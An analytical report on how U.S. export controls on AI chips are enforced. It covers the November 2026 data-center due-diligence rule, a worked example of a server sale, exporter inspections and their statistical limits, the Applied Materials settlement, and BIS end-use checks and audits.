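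BIS also suggested that exporters look more closely at data centers above 10 megawatts, according to National Law Review. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts could run about 980 servers, or more than 7,800 chips, not counting the power needed for cooling. The November 2026 threshold of 12 million TPP corresponds to 95 of these servers, which need only about one megawatt. A seller that gave extra scrutiny only to sites above 10 megawatts would therefore miss smaller data centers that could exceed the newer threshold several times over.

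The 2025 document was guidance, so ignoring it was not in itself a violation. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind And Replace* (2025) interpreted it as an attempt to get companies to adopt stricter checks voluntarily by threatening more enforcement. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) advised companies to update their internal policies because BIS could count a failure to do so against them in a later case.

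### What the November 2026 rule adds

Section 744.24, the control on data centers that rent computing power to Chinese-owned and other restricted companies, largely reverses the general guidance's lenient default. Under Note 3 to the section, a seller that wants to show it lacked knowledge must obtain information about the data center's checks on its own customers and be able to produce it, even if nothing about the deal looks suspicious.

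The checks must cover whether persons in Macau or a Group D:5 country directly or indirectly own or control any customer. This is broader than the license requirement, which depends on where a customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. For example, a Singaporean start-up controlled by an investor who lives in Shenzhen might have no Chinese parent company, but the data center's checks should still reveal the investor. National Law Review quotes BIS as explaining that it wants to stop companies from escaping the rule through restructurings and spinoffs. Holland & Knight thinks the note may widen the meaning of "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership. If so, the start-up's use of the data center would count toward the threshold.

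Under Note 3, if a data center declines or is unable to provide enough information, this is "a red flag that presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'" unless the seller resolves it before proceeding. Law firms emphasize different parts of this rule. Katten warns that BIS will presume that the seller knows of a prohibited use, while National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) calls the missing information a red flag that the seller must resolve.

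With an ordinary red flag, officials have to persuade a judge or the other party to a settlement that the exporter's behavior shows awareness of a high probability. Under Note 3's presumption, they can start from the missing information, and the seller has to show that it resolved the problem before it shipped. The note covers data center operators that are unable to answer as well as those that refuse, so the seller is in the same position whether an operator is hiding something or can't name its customers because of a privacy law or a confidentiality clause.

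It is less clear what happens if a seller ships without the information and the data center turns out to have no restricted customers. BIS could argue that the seller had presumptive knowledge and therefore needed a license. The seller could reply that nobody can know something that is false, and that these chips were never destined for a restricted use.

BIS had already used a presumption for chip foundries in its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), under which a foundry must treat certain advanced chips as restricted AI chips unless it can establish otherwise. One way to do so was to attest to the finished chip's technical characteristics, such as its number of transistors, which an engineer can check. A server seller, by contrast, has to overcome its presumption with facts about who owns companies it may never have dealt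 with.

When the seller gives the required notice about later changes of use, it must also tell the recipient to follow the know-your-customer guidance. The notice makes it harder for a data center to claim later that it didn't know, but the seller learns nothing new by sending it.

### One sale, step by step

Suppose a server maker in California receives an order from a distributor in Kuala Lumpur for 200 servers with eight H100 chips each. The distributor plans to resell them to the operator of a data center in Johor. The operator will rent most of them to a single tenant, whose name it has promised to keep secret. The operator's ultimate parent is an American company, so the sale is exempt from the license otherwise required for exports to Malaysia. Whether it can go ahead without a license then depends on the catch-all controls.

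| Subject | What the server maker can confirm independently | What rests on someone's word |
|---|---|---|
| The servers | Chip type, number, serial numbers and TPP | Nothing |
| The distributor | Registration, Entity List status, past orders from the server maker | That it has no other buyer in mind |
| The operator | Its American parent, the building, the power supply | Its other tenants, its links to other sites |
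| The tenant | Nothing until someone names it; then its registration and perhaps its registered owners | Who controls it, whom it works for |
| Use after delivery | Whatever the contracts allow it to inspect | Later tenants and later changes of use |

The server maker can calculate without a site visit that a tenant with a Chinese parent would exceed the section 744.24 threshold if it rented 95 of the 200 servers.

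A search of the company register and the Entity List takes minutes, but it won't reveal whether the distributor has a second, undisclosed buyer. The server maker can check the distributor's account by contacting the operator at an address it found independently, delivering straight to the data center, and sending its own technicians to install the machines. A distributor might object for an innocent reason, such as fear that the server maker will take over its customer, but the server maker would still have to treat the objection as a red flag.

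If the operator's American parent is a listed company, its public filings may name its main subsidiaries. The server maker has to identify the parent anyway, because it must file a monthly report with BIS to use the exemption. According to National Law Review, the report covers the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, and the type, TPP and quantity of the goods. A visit can establish that the site has enough room and power for 200 servers.

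The tenants and network links are harder to confirm. Servers that the tenant already rents at another of the operator's sites may also count toward the threshold. Only the operator's contracts and network settings would show whether they do, and the server maker normally doesn't see either.

As long as the operator refuses to identify the tenant or describe its ownership, the server maker has presumptive knowledge under Note 3. It can decline the sale, apply for a license or keep asking. Suppose it keeps asking, and the operator eventually signs a confidentiality agreement and names a two-year-old company in Singapore. The tenant's ultimate parent could still be in China despite the Singapore address.

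Singapore's company register is open to the public, so the server maker can look up the tenant's shareholders. If the largest is a holding company in the British Virgin Islands, where shareholder records are generally closed to outsiders, the server maker must rely on documents the tenant chooses to provide. Even a complete chart of owners might not show a private agreement that lets someone else direct the company.

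The server maker also needs to know whom the tenant works for. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) recommends asking who ultimately benefits from the computing and whether an intermediary is training models for a restricted company. In this sale, the answer would be in the tenant's contract with its client. The information would pass from the tenant to the server maker through the operator and perhaps the distributor.

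**After delivery.** Katten advises data center owners, lenders and suppliers to write contracts that prohibit restricted use and resale and preserve the right to audit, suspend or terminate. But the server maker's contract is with the distributor. To inspect the tenant's use of the servers, it would need the distributor to impose those terms on the operator, and the operator to impose them on the tenant. If any of these contracts left out the audit right, the server maker would have no contractual right to inspect.

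If the operator's parent were Malaysian, the sale would need a license, and officials would review it before the servers left California. The officials might have intelligence about the tenant that the server maker lacks. Otherwise they would have much the same information, because the application would repeat what the operator and tenant had told the server maker.

### Written assurances

Much of the information that a seller takes on someone's word comes in a signed statement. In a typical end-use statement, the customer names the end user, describes the use and promises not to resell the goods to restricted parties. The statement is weak evidence that the customer will keep that promise, because a smuggler would sign it too. It is better evidence of what the seller asked and what the seller could reasonably have believed when it shipped the goods.

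Assurances are more useful when they are specific. A promise to comply with all applicable export laws is hard to disprove, but if an operator states that servers with certain serial numbers will stay at a given address and that a named tenant will use 80 of them, a visitor or a later document could contradict each claim. The EAR also forbids making false statements to BIS, even indirectly through an exporter, so the signer takes on some legal risk, though this matters little to a shell company that expects to disappear within a year.

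To qualify for case-by-case review under the January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, an exporter must certify several things (Federal Register, 2026). One is that the chips undergo independent testing in the United States, which gives officials a laboratory report that doesn't depend on the buyer. Another is that the buyer has demonstrated sufficient security procedures, and here the exporter relies largely on what the buyer has shown it.

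An operator can get past Note 3 more easily by supplying detailed false information than by honestly refusing to supply any. The presumption applies when a data center declines or is unable to provide sufficient information, so a seller that receives a convincing but forged set of customer checks will see no gap to resolve. The seller may still have knowledge if it notices inconsistencies and ships anyway, but it may well notice none.

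### Industry's objections and the government's case

The most immediate objection is cost. Holland & Knight foresee a significant new compliance burden for companies throughout the AI supply chain. Under Katten's advice, a data center would have to screen its customers' beneficial owners, collect statements about how they will use the chips, and track the computing power that each group of related customers has across linked sites. The burden would be heavier for a small server reseller, which may have one person for the job, than for a large chipmaker, which can spread the cost of a compliance department over billions of dollars in sales.

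An exporter may also be unable to get some of the information. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* raised this problem with the Affiliates Rule, which automatically extends Entity List restrictions to companies that listed parties own by at least 50 percent. BIS told license applicants who couldn't determine the ownership shares to describe their efforts and explain why they had failed. The law firm hoped that a public internet search would be enough for smaller exporters, which lack the government's resources, but it could not say how much diligence BIS expected. The rule is currently suspended, and BIS has extended the suspension beyond November 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges*. But the information is at least as hard to get under section 744.24, where the seller is asking about its customer's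 customers.

Data centers also have commercial reasons to keep their customer lists private. A supplier might sell cloud services itself or have invested in a rival operator, and a tenant may not want competitors to know how much computing power it is renting. Note 3 calls for information "regarding" the data center's checks, which might allow a summary without names. That would protect the tenants' privacy, but the seller could not verify it. An outside auditor who saw the names and gave the seller only the result could ease the problem, if BIS accepted the auditor's findings.

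The vagueness of "sufficient information" may be a bigger problem for companies than the cost of gathering it. A seller can budget for the work if it knows which documents it needs. Without a list, a cautious company might turn away honest customers while a less cautious rival keeps selling to them, and neither would know whether it had met the standard until BIS investigated. But a fixed list would show smugglers which documents to forge.

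BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. If sellers had no duty to ask about tenants, a Chinese company could rent chips it isn't allowed to buy, and everyone in the chain could truthfully say they hadn't been told. The seller is in a good position to ask. It deals with the customer before the chips leave and can refuse to ship them, and a data center that wants scarce hardware has a strong reason to answer. BIS has no comparable leverage over an operator in Johor until the operator needs something from the United States.

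BIS's enforcement statements reflect the same view of sellers. In June 2026 the German company Robert Bosch agreed to pay about $36 million for shipping sensors and automotive software to Huawei and its affiliates without licenses. According to BIS, its head of export enforcement, David Peters, said that Bosch could have avoided the violations by showing the "increased vigilance" that BIS expects. But Bosch's customers were on the Entity List, so it could have found them by searching the list for their names. The case doesn't show how much vigilance BIS would expect from a seller that doesn't know who owns its customer's customer.

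Whether the new duty is reasonable depends partly on how BIS treats a seller that asks the right questions and still gets a false answer. If BIS accepts a thorough file as a defense, sellers have a good reason to investigate. If it treats every diversion as proof that the seller should have asked more, careful companies may stop selling to smaller foreign data centers, including honest ones.

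## What can an inspection of the exporting company establish?

In a company inspection, officials or independent auditors read the exporter's records of its customers and shipments, interview staff and sometimes count stock. They can usually tell whether the exporter followed its own procedures and whether its paperwork matches what it shipped. They have much more trouble telling whether a buyer lied to the exporter.

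### Legal powers and records

American officials can demand almost anything in an exporter's files. The U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement* lets the Commerce Department require books and records from anyone subject to the export control statute, compel testimony, and search or detain goods. Under BIS's *Part 762*, the record-keeping part of the EAR, BIS usually asks for the records first, issues a subpoena if the company refuses, and can go to federal court if the company ignores it. Foreign companies with record-keeping duties under the EAR must also hand over records on request, but the subpoena procedure appears only in the paragraph on people located in the United States.

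Exporters must keep contracts, accounts, correspondence, memoranda and notes for five years from the latest of the export, any re-export or diversion they know about, and the end of the transaction. An exporter that never learns of a diversion can therefore discard these records sooner than one that does.

A company normally doesn't have to keep records of inquiries it turned down, but it must if a reasonably prudent exporter would have expected the proposed deal to lead to a violation. An inspector can compare these refusals with similar orders that the company accepted.

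The recordkeeping duty covers records that a company makes or obtains. Sellers generally don't have to write down why they trusted a buyer, except under the stricter November 2026 data center rule. A thin file could therefore mean that nobody checked the buyer, or that someone checked carefully by phone without making a record.

Compliance programs, meaning a company's written procedures and the staff who run them, are voluntary under the American statute. Officials should ordinarily count a good program in the company's favor when they set a civil penalty. An inspector who finds no procedures has found a weakness, but still has to look for a violation.

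### How an inspection proceeds

Inspectors first have to choose which companies to visit. In Britain, the Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU), which handles licensing, contacts companies after they first obtain certain licenses and then returns at intervals that depend on risk. The ECJU aims to revisit a company within six to eight months of finding it non-compliant, according to the UK government's annual report on strategic export controls for 2025.

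In Japan, companies send in a self-assessment checklist before the visit. METI's *外為法法令遵守立入検査の結果について* (2025), a report on inspections in fiscal 2024, describes how inspectors go through the checklist with the staff and check documents along the way. METI can inspect any exporter whether or not it suspects a violation, but it concentrates on companies that hold bulk licenses or have registered a compliance program.

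BIS's *Export Compliance Guidelines* (January 2017) contain a detailed self-audit plan for companies that could also guide an inspection visit. Auditors collect the written procedures, interview people at all levels, and look for differences between the manual and what staff do. They also sample completed customer screenings and spot-check export documents. The interviews matter because a manual might require the compliance office to approve every new customer, while a warehouse clerk explains that urgent orders go out first and get approval later.

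For physical goods, an inspector can also compare stock with sales. Suppose a server maker starts the year with 400 servers, builds 3,000 and ends with 300. It must have disposed of 3,100. If its sales records account for only 3,040, the other 60 need an explanation. This is a good way to catch shipments that a company didn't record, but it can't detect when a buyer sends a recorded server somewhere else.

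After the visit, British inspectors give one of four grades, from compliant to non-compliant, and report every non-compliant result to HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC). METI tells a company that there were no findings, that it needs to make improvements, or that it has serious failings. If the company doesn't act, METI may refuse the company's next checklist. In its guidelines, BIS advises companies to audit their corrections within a year.

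### Routine inspections in other countries

ECJU carried out 383 compliance checks in 2025, up from 270 in 2024 and 244 in 2023. The published outcomes add up to 362.

| Type of check, UK, 2025 | Compliant | Generally compliant | Not fully compliant | Non-compliant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26 | 17 | 16 | 19 | 78 |
| Routine | 82 | 60 | 42 | 40 | 224 |
| Revisit | 38 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 60 |

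Overall, about 18 percent of these checks ended in the worst grade. ECJU sent 66 warning letters and suspended two companies' licenses.

These figures show fairly well how companies handle their licenses, but little about how they handle catch-all duties. ECJU visits holders of particular kinds of license to check that they are meeting the terms, so it wouldn't select a company that has only ever sold unlisted goods and has never applied for a license. The reasons for non-compliant grades were missing undertakings (signed promises from recipients), missing approvals from the Ministry of Defence, forbidden destinations, forbidden goods, and the lack of a valid license. The last of these could include catch-all breaches, but the statistics don't separate such cases.

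Britain counts its catch-all cases separately. In 2025 officials stopped unlisted goods from leaving the country in 77 cases because of a risk of military use or use in weapons of mass destruction. In these cases officials used their own power to impose a license requirement at the border, so the count doesn't measure how often exporters noticed a suspicious buyer themselves, or how often they should have.

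HMRC also received 267 voluntary disclosures in 2025, in which exporters reported their own possible violations. That is about four times the number of inspections that found non-compliance, although some of the disclosures may have followed an inspection.

Japan's inspections can cover more of a company's catch-all duties because they examine its whole compliance program. METI revised the checklist in May 2025 as part of the same reforms that widened its catch-all control, according to its *外国為替令等（補完的輸出規制等）の改正の概要について* (2025). But METI's three grades describe the program in general, and a company with good procedures can still have misjudged a particular buyer.

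METI carried out 90 compliance inspections in fiscal 2021, all remotely because of the pandemic. METI's *外為法法令遵守立入検査結果について* (2022) reports that 75 of them were at companies with registered compliance programs. But companies without registered programs accounted for 71 percent of the violation cases that METI closed in fiscal 2024, according to METI's *外為法違反事案の分析結果について* (2025). This suggests that METI mostly inspects a different group of companies from the one where most known violations occur. It doesn't prove that registration makes companies more careful, because the years differ and there may be many more unregistered exporters.

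The same analysis classified 69 percent of the cases as minor, and METI imposed no sanctions for deliberate, serious violations that year. Either such violations were rare, or METI's methods were better at finding mistakes than deception.

German customs offices also audit exporters. *Zoll- und Außenprüfungen & Audits beim AEO und anderen Bewilligungsinhabern*, a course outline from the training provider HZA-Seminare, lists foreign-trade audits separately from ordinary customs audits. Comparable inspection counts for Germany and the Netherlands are not readily available, so it is hard to tell how often either country checks compliance with catch-all controls.

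### The American approach and Applied Materials

The United States relies more on advice, investigations and settlements. In fiscal 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered 35,516 telephone and email inquiries, sent 455 warning letters and completed 53 administrative enforcement actions. The enforcement summary in BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* has no figure for routine inspections of exporters. On request, BIS will also review an American organization's written compliance program for free, but only once. The reviewers compare the program with BIS's guidelines, so they learn what the company intends to do but not what it has shipped.

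Warning letters and enforcement actions usually start from a suspicion, so they don't show what share of ordinary exporters comply. The statute also keeps information from inspections and investigations confidential unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. Outsiders therefore learn most from cases that end in a published settlement.

One of the most detailed cases involves Applied Materials, a California maker of chip manufacturing equipment. In February 2026 it agreed to pay $252.5 million for 56 violations, most of them unlicensed shipments of ion implanters, machines that embed charged atoms in silicon wafers. The penalty was the legal maximum, twice the value of the goods.

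BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) draws largely on the company's own documents to reconstruct how its machines reached SMIC, a Chinese chip foundry, without a license. In September 2020 BIS sent Applied Materials an is-informed notice requiring a license for certain exports to SMIC, and in December it put SMIC on the Entity List. The company had been preparing for such restrictions since the spring. It began to build SMIC's machines partly in Massachusetts and ship them, with nearly all the remaining parts, to South Korea for final assembly and testing. The machines then went from South Korea to SMIC.

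The company's trade compliance staff believed that the work in South Korea "substantially transformed" the machines, making them foreign products outside the EAR. That test comes from customs law, and the EAR doesn't use it. The company's software blocked shipments to SMIC, but employees overrode the block whenever a shipment passed a checklist based on the wrong test. Applied Materials (2026) blamed a misunderstanding of the regulations. BIS's order also describes the staff's conclusion as a mistake, and it quotes emails about the commercial pressure. The day after the notice arrived, one manager told employees to go "into hyper drive" on South Korea.

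An auditor who checked only for procedures might have rated Applied Materials well. The company had a compliance program, an automatic block and a written checklist, and it had applied for more than 100 licenses for SMIC alone. To find the error, the auditor would have had to trace a shipment through the override and ask which EAR provision the checklist's test was based on.

The case was easier in one respect than many AI chip cases would be, because nobody concealed the buyer. SMIC placed the orders, managers discussed SMIC by name, and BIS had told the exporter in writing that it needed a license. The investigators had to establish what the machines legally were and where they went, but they didn't have to work out who was behind a front company.

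Under the settlement, Applied Materials must conduct internal audits of its 2026 and 2027 exports and send each report to BIS by the following July 1. The audits must largely follow the module in BIS's guidelines, and the company must give BIS documents on any possible violations they uncover. BIS has also suspended a three-year ban on the company's exports, which it can activate if the company doesn't pay the penalty or submit the audits on time. Bad results alone wouldn't activate the ban, so the company has less reason to hide them.

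The audits cover chipmaking equipment that goes to China or moves within it. If a customer in another country secretly forwarded a machine to China, the shipment might never appear on the auditors' list. The company is also examining its own work, because the order requires only an internal audit. BIS's guidelines recommend dealing with conflicts of interest between auditors and the divisions they audit, and occasionally bringing in outsiders.

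### Checking a license and judging a suspicion

Suppose a company has a license to ship 200 AI servers to a data center in Malaysia. An inspector can look up the chips' total processing performance (TPP) on the data sheet, match the serial numbers on the packing lists to the license, and add up the quantities. If the company shipped 210, it needed another license for the extra ten, regardless of what anyone believed about the buyer.

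If the servers went to Osaka, where the list doesn't require a license, the inspector has to decide whether someone at the company knew, or avoided finding out, that a restricted company would use them. Emails, order histories and notes of sales calls may help, but often none is conclusive. For example, a two-year-old company that pays in advance for 100 servers may be a front or a start-up with a rich investor.

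British inspectors agreed their grading criteria with HMRC so that different inspectors would reach the same result. The criteria cover problems such as typing errors, wrong license numbers and forbidden destinations. It would be much harder to write criteria for whether an employee should have found an email odd. Depending on how strict they were, inspectors could blame an honest company for failing to guess what only became clear later, or excuse a company that preferred not to ask.

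The seller's file also tends to contain less information about parties further down the chain. It may have 40 pages about the distributor but only one sentence about the tenant that will use the machines. An inspector can ask why the seller accepted that sentence, but can't check it against the tenant's own contracts.

### Sixty clean files

Inspectors rarely read every file, so what they can conclude depends on the sample. Suppose an inspector draws 60 files at random from the 2,000 shipments a company made last year and finds no defects. If 5 percent of all the files were defective, the chance of drawing 60 clean ones would be about 0.95^60, or 4.6 percent, so the inspector can be 95 percent confident that the defect rate is below about 5 percent.

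Five percent of 2,000 is still 100 shipments. To get the limit down to 1 percent, the inspector would need nearly 300 clean files.

The calculation works well for defects such as a missing license, a wrong classification or a skipped customer screening. It assumes that the inspector will recognize a defective file, but a smuggler's competent false end-use statement makes the file look complete and consistent, which is what the inspector checks for. The company named in the statement exists, has a real address and isn't on the Entity List. The statement is signed in the right place, and the stated use fits the order.

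If only some violations leave a visible trace in the file, the inspector has to divide the 4.9 percent by the share that do.

| Share of violations visible in the file | Highest violation rate that 60 clean files leave plausible |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4.9% |
| 50% | 9.7% |
| 10% | 49% |
| 0% | No limit |

No reliable figure exists for this share in AI chip sales, and it would vary with the smugglers' skill and the sellers' care. An inspector who reports a violation rate below 5 percent is assuming that this share is 100 percent.

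A random sample can also miss violations concentrated in one customer. If ten of the 2,000 shipments went to one front company, a random sample of 60 would miss all ten about 74 percent of the time. The inspector would do better to target new customers with large orders. But a targeted sample can't support a claim about the other files. For the same reason, ECJU's results, which come partly from visits based on risk and intelligence, don't give the violation rate for all British license holders.

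METI's *安全保障貿易管理ガイダンス（入門編）第三版（案）に関する意見公募手続の結果について* (2026), a summary of public comments on draft guidance, includes a complaint about false end-user declarations, borrowed names and dummy companies. The commenter feared that Japan's catch-all control had effectively stopped working and that honest exporters were losing business to dishonest ones. The complaint relied on talk within the industry, so it is weak evidence of how common these practices are. METI promised to keep administering the controls properly but did not address whether the complaint was true.

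### Ignored warnings and later proof

But smugglers don't always produce perfect files, and some sellers will make the sale without being deceived. BIS's audit materials include a list of yes-or-no questions about red flags, such as whether a freight forwarder is the final destination. If an employee answered "no" but the delivery address belongs to a freight forwarder, the inspector has found a warning that the company ignored. An inspector may also find that nobody asked about the end user, or that the sales department could release an order that compliance staff had put on hold.

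Comparing files can reveal more than reading them one at a time. Three supposedly unrelated buyers might share a telephone number, or submit end-use statements with the same spelling mistake. A random sample of 60 files would probably not include all three, but a search of the whole customer database could find them in minutes.

Inspections also seem to improve companies' procedures. In Britain in 2025, 63 percent of revisited companies were fully compliant, compared with 37 percent of those inspected routinely. Some improvement was likely anyway, because revisits follow unusually bad results and companies know the inspectors are coming back. Inspectors also grade mostly licenses and paperwork, and a company can fix its paperwork without getting better at spotting a front company.

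The prospect of an inspection gives companies a reason to look for violations themselves. Under BIS's guidelines, a company receives substantial credit for voluntary disclosure only if it reports the violation before the government learns of it from another source. According to BIS, Bosch voluntarily disclosed its shipments to Huawei after they had continued for four years.

The strongest argument for inspecting catch-all compliance may be that it makes a company's knowledge easier to prove later. If an inspector warns a company in March that one of its distributors won't name its customers, the company can't plausibly claim in June that it hadn't noticed. The record-keeping rules also help. A company that stores copies instead of originals needs a system that preserves the first version and logs every change, so an employee who adds a customer check to the records after the fact risks leaving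 evidence of the change.

Companies can respond to inspections by writing less down. A sales team that expects inspectors to read its emails may discuss awkward customers by telephone, and inspectors could then learn about those conversations only through interviews. BIS would need evidence that the team was deliberately avoiding written records before it could penalize the team for doing so.

Inspectors may not read even a revealing file until someone learns from another source that the goods were diverted. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that servers reached China through intermediaries in Southeast Asia. In such a case, an inspector at the American exporter might see only an ordinary sale to a company in the region, and would have no reason to look at the file again until the servers were found to be missing from their stated destination.

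## How does an end-use check work, and how reliable is it?

An end-use check is a visit by American officials to a foreign company that has bought, or wants to buy, items subject to the EAR. The officials try to find out whether the company is what it claims to be, has the items, and uses them as it said it would. A visit can expose lies that an inspector reading the exporter's file would miss, for example when the end user's registered office is an empty room.

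BIS makes two kinds of end-use check. It does a pre-license check while considering a license application, to confirm that the companies named in the application exist and seem suitable to receive the goods. It does a post-shipment verification after delivery. According to Diaz Trade Law's *BIS End-Use Checks*, these verifications can cover shipments that had a license, used a license exception or needed no license.

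For sales under a catch-all control, a post-shipment verification is often the only check available, because a pre-license check starts from a license application, and an exporter that sees no sign of a restricted user doesn't file one. If a company ships servers to Osaka without a license, BIS can check the sale only after the servers have left, and only if someone picks the shipment out of the export records.

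### The five steps

The Commerce Department OIG's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), published in May, divides a check into targeting, scheduling, inspection, documentation and reporting. (The OIG is the Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog.)

In the targeting step, BIS specialists search shipping records, license records and intelligence reports for high-risk shipments, buyers and destinations. BIS gives them a list of priorities each year, and a supervisor approves their choices.

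The specialist then notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and the officer who will make the visit arranges it with the American embassy. The company usually receives a letter identifying the transactions in question, with a request to set a date as soon as possible. It therefore knows in advance that officials are coming and which goods they want to see.

Export control officers stationed at embassies and consulates make most of the visits. Pairs of special agents travel from the United States to countries that the officers don't cover. During a visit, the officer meets people who know the business and the transaction, and reads the air waybills, invoices and customs declarations. The officer also asks to see the item, or evidence of what happened to it.

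After the check, the officer writes a trip report and recommends a rating. The specialist has five days to enter the results in BIS's case management system, and a supervisor decides on the final rating. The specialist then takes whatever action the rating requires.

| Rating | Meaning | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable | The company is using the item in line with the license and the EAR | No further action |
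| Unfavorable | There are signs of unauthorized use, diversion or another violation | The specialist puts the parties on BIS's watch list and opens an investigative lead |
| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check | The specialist puts the parties on the watch list and may nominate them for the Unverified List |

An investigative lead is a preliminary inquiry that can turn into a criminal or administrative case. BIS uses the watch list to identify license applications that need closer review because they involve listed parties. The list is less useful for catch-all controls, because a sale made without a license produces no application to review.

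The meaning of a "favorable" rating also depends on the kind of check. Before shipment, there is no item to inspect, so the rating can only mean that the buyer seems reliable.

### The Unverified List

The Unverified List names foreign parties whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm for reasons outside the US government's control. A company may be unable to show what happened to the goods, officials may be unable to find it, or its government may have prevented the visit. When BIS introduced the list in 2002, it treated a listed party's involvement in a deal as a red flag for exporters.

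The list now has stronger effects. Exporters can't use license exceptions for a listed party and must file electronic export information for shipments to it. The party can still buy goods that don't need a license, but the exporter must first obtain a signed statement in which the party confirms its identity, acknowledges its duties under the EAR and agrees to future checks.

BIS can list a company as "unverified" without finding a violation. Diaz Trade Law notes that a customer may fail a check because it moved offices without updating its registration, or because a receptionist didn't pass on the embassy's letter. The label therefore covers both smugglers who have disappeared and honest companies with poor administration, and officials may not know which they are dealing with.

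### When a government blocks the visit

American officials can't enter a building in Shenzhen or Johor on their own authority, and BIS has no police force abroad to make foreign companies hand over their records. *Export Enforcement*, BIS's review of 2024, says the agency completed its 1,440-plus checks that year with the help of foreign governments.

BIS has export control officers in Beijing, but they need permission from China's Ministry of Commerce to visit a company there. According to the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide*, applicants for a license to export listed items worth more than $50,000 to China also generally need an end-user statement from the ministry.

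On October 7, 2022, BIS (2022) made a host government's sustained lack of cooperation a ground for adding a company to the Entity List. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* describes the timetable in the accompanying policy. If a check has not taken place within 60 days of BIS's request, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. If the host government is still preventing the check 60 days after that listing, BIS starts the process for the Entity List. A company on neither list can therefore face an Entity List decision little more than four months after the first request.

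BIS added 31 Chinese parties, including the memory chip maker YMTC, to the Unverified List the same day (Export Compliance Daily, 2022). It also removed nine parties, seven of which it had listed only that February, so companies can get off the list fairly quickly.

The policy puts pressure on the Chinese government by threatening its companies, and BIS acknowledged that a company could be listed for reasons outside its control. Chinese rules make the company's position worse. TIMEWELL, a Japanese company, writes that China's 2026 system for reporting export control violations covers anyone who accepts a foreign government's on-site verification without authorization. A 2022 draft of China's dual-use regulations contained a similar ban, and CISTEC, a Japanese organization that advises exporters, warned that it could leave companies caught between the two governments. A Chinese buyer may therefore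 need its own ministry's approval before it can pass an American check.

BIS officials have said that China's cooperation improved. In December 2022, BIS head Alan Estevez described a recent "change in attitude" at the Chinese ministry, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing ‘Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022). Two years later, BIS enforcement chief Matthew Axelrod said China had been more helpful since its coronavirus lockdowns ended, according to The Star's *Senior US official praises China’s cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (2024).

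BIS approved 62 post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2022 and 238 in fiscal 2023, before the number fell to 174, according to the Commerce Department OIG's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026). These figures fit the officials' account, but they can't show whether the threat of listing caused the improvement, because the new policy and the end of the lockdowns both came in the first three months of fiscal 2023. BIS may also have approved more checks because it wanted more.

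BIS can secure a company's consent in advance through its validated end-user program, which lets approved companies receive certain goods without individual licenses. Applicants must agree in writing to periodic on-site reviews. But in an audit covering fiscal 2015 to 2017, the inspector general found that no on-site reviews of exports under the program had taken place.

### The May 2026 audit

The inspector general's May 2026 audit is the most detailed public account of what BIS does with the results of its end-use checks. It covers fiscal 2022 and 2023, when BIS was trying to keep goods from reaching Russia and Belarus, often through third countries. BIS's system contained 2,988 checks for those two years, 676 of them marked as primarily related to Russia or Belarus.

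| Fiscal year | Favorable | Unfavorable | Unverified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 143 | 2 | 29 | 174 |
| 2023 | 401 | 36 | 65 | 502 |
| Both years | 544 | 38 | 94 | 676 |

The auditors reviewed 157 of these checks in detail. They included all 132 rated unfavorable or unverified and used their judgment to choose 25 rated favorable. They also interviewed the eight specialists who selected the checks, along with their supervisors.

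The official system lacked shipping records or other supporting evidence for 111 of the 157 checks (71 percent). Specialists later produced additional documents for 79 of the 111, but for seven checks they could find no documents at all, including the trip report.

The 71 percent figure doesn't describe all 676 checks, because 84 percent of the auditors' sample had bad ratings, compared with about 20 percent of all the checks. But at least 86 of the 132 checks with bad ratings lacked records, even if all 25 favorable checks in the sample did too. The audit provides much less evidence about the 544 favorable checks, since the auditors looked at fewer than one in twenty of them and didn't choose them at random.

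The supervisor who sets the final rating doesn't go on the visit, so if the specialist leaves out the photographs and invoices, the supervisor has to rely on the officer's summary. If those records are in a former employee's mailbox, nobody can later check a favorable rating against them.

BIS also followed up many of the bad results late or not at all. Seven of the 38 unfavorable checks had no investigative lead, although BIS's rules required one. BIS told the auditors that it should add a party to the watch list within days of closing an unverified check. It did so on time for only 26 of the 94 unverified checks. For another 53, it took at least 60 days to add the party, and in one of those cases it took 706. In the remaining 15 cases, BIS had not added the party at all. It added 19 parties only after the auditors asked about them.

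BIS put parties from only eight of the 94 unverified checks on the Unverified List. Nomination isn't mandatory, but specialists said they should have nominated parties in 19 more cases. In one of these, a company had ignored BIS's request and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the goods were supposed to go. The officer recommended listing it, but nobody submitted the nomination. Supervisors blamed staff turnover, and BIS attributed the watch-list delays to its heavy workload after the new sanctions on Russia.

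The problems began with how the specialists chose which shipments to check. Most gave no indication that they used BIS's annual priorities, and one didn't know the document. One searched shipments from the previous 12 months, while another went back five years. None did a risk assessment or recorded why they had chosen particular shipments. They searched mostly by hand, which a senior BIS official compared to looking for a needle in a haystack.

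### The same problems in 2020 and in China

The Commerce Department inspector general's *Lack of Defined Processes and Procedures* (2020) described many of these weaknesses six years earlier. It covered 3,106 checks that BIS completed in fiscal 2015 to 2017. Specialists used different methods to select shipments. The auditors tested five targeting criteria and found that the reason recorded in the system matched the applicable criterion at most 66 percent of the time. For 46 percent of the checks, the system showed the same opening and closing date, so managers couldn't tell how long those checks had taken.

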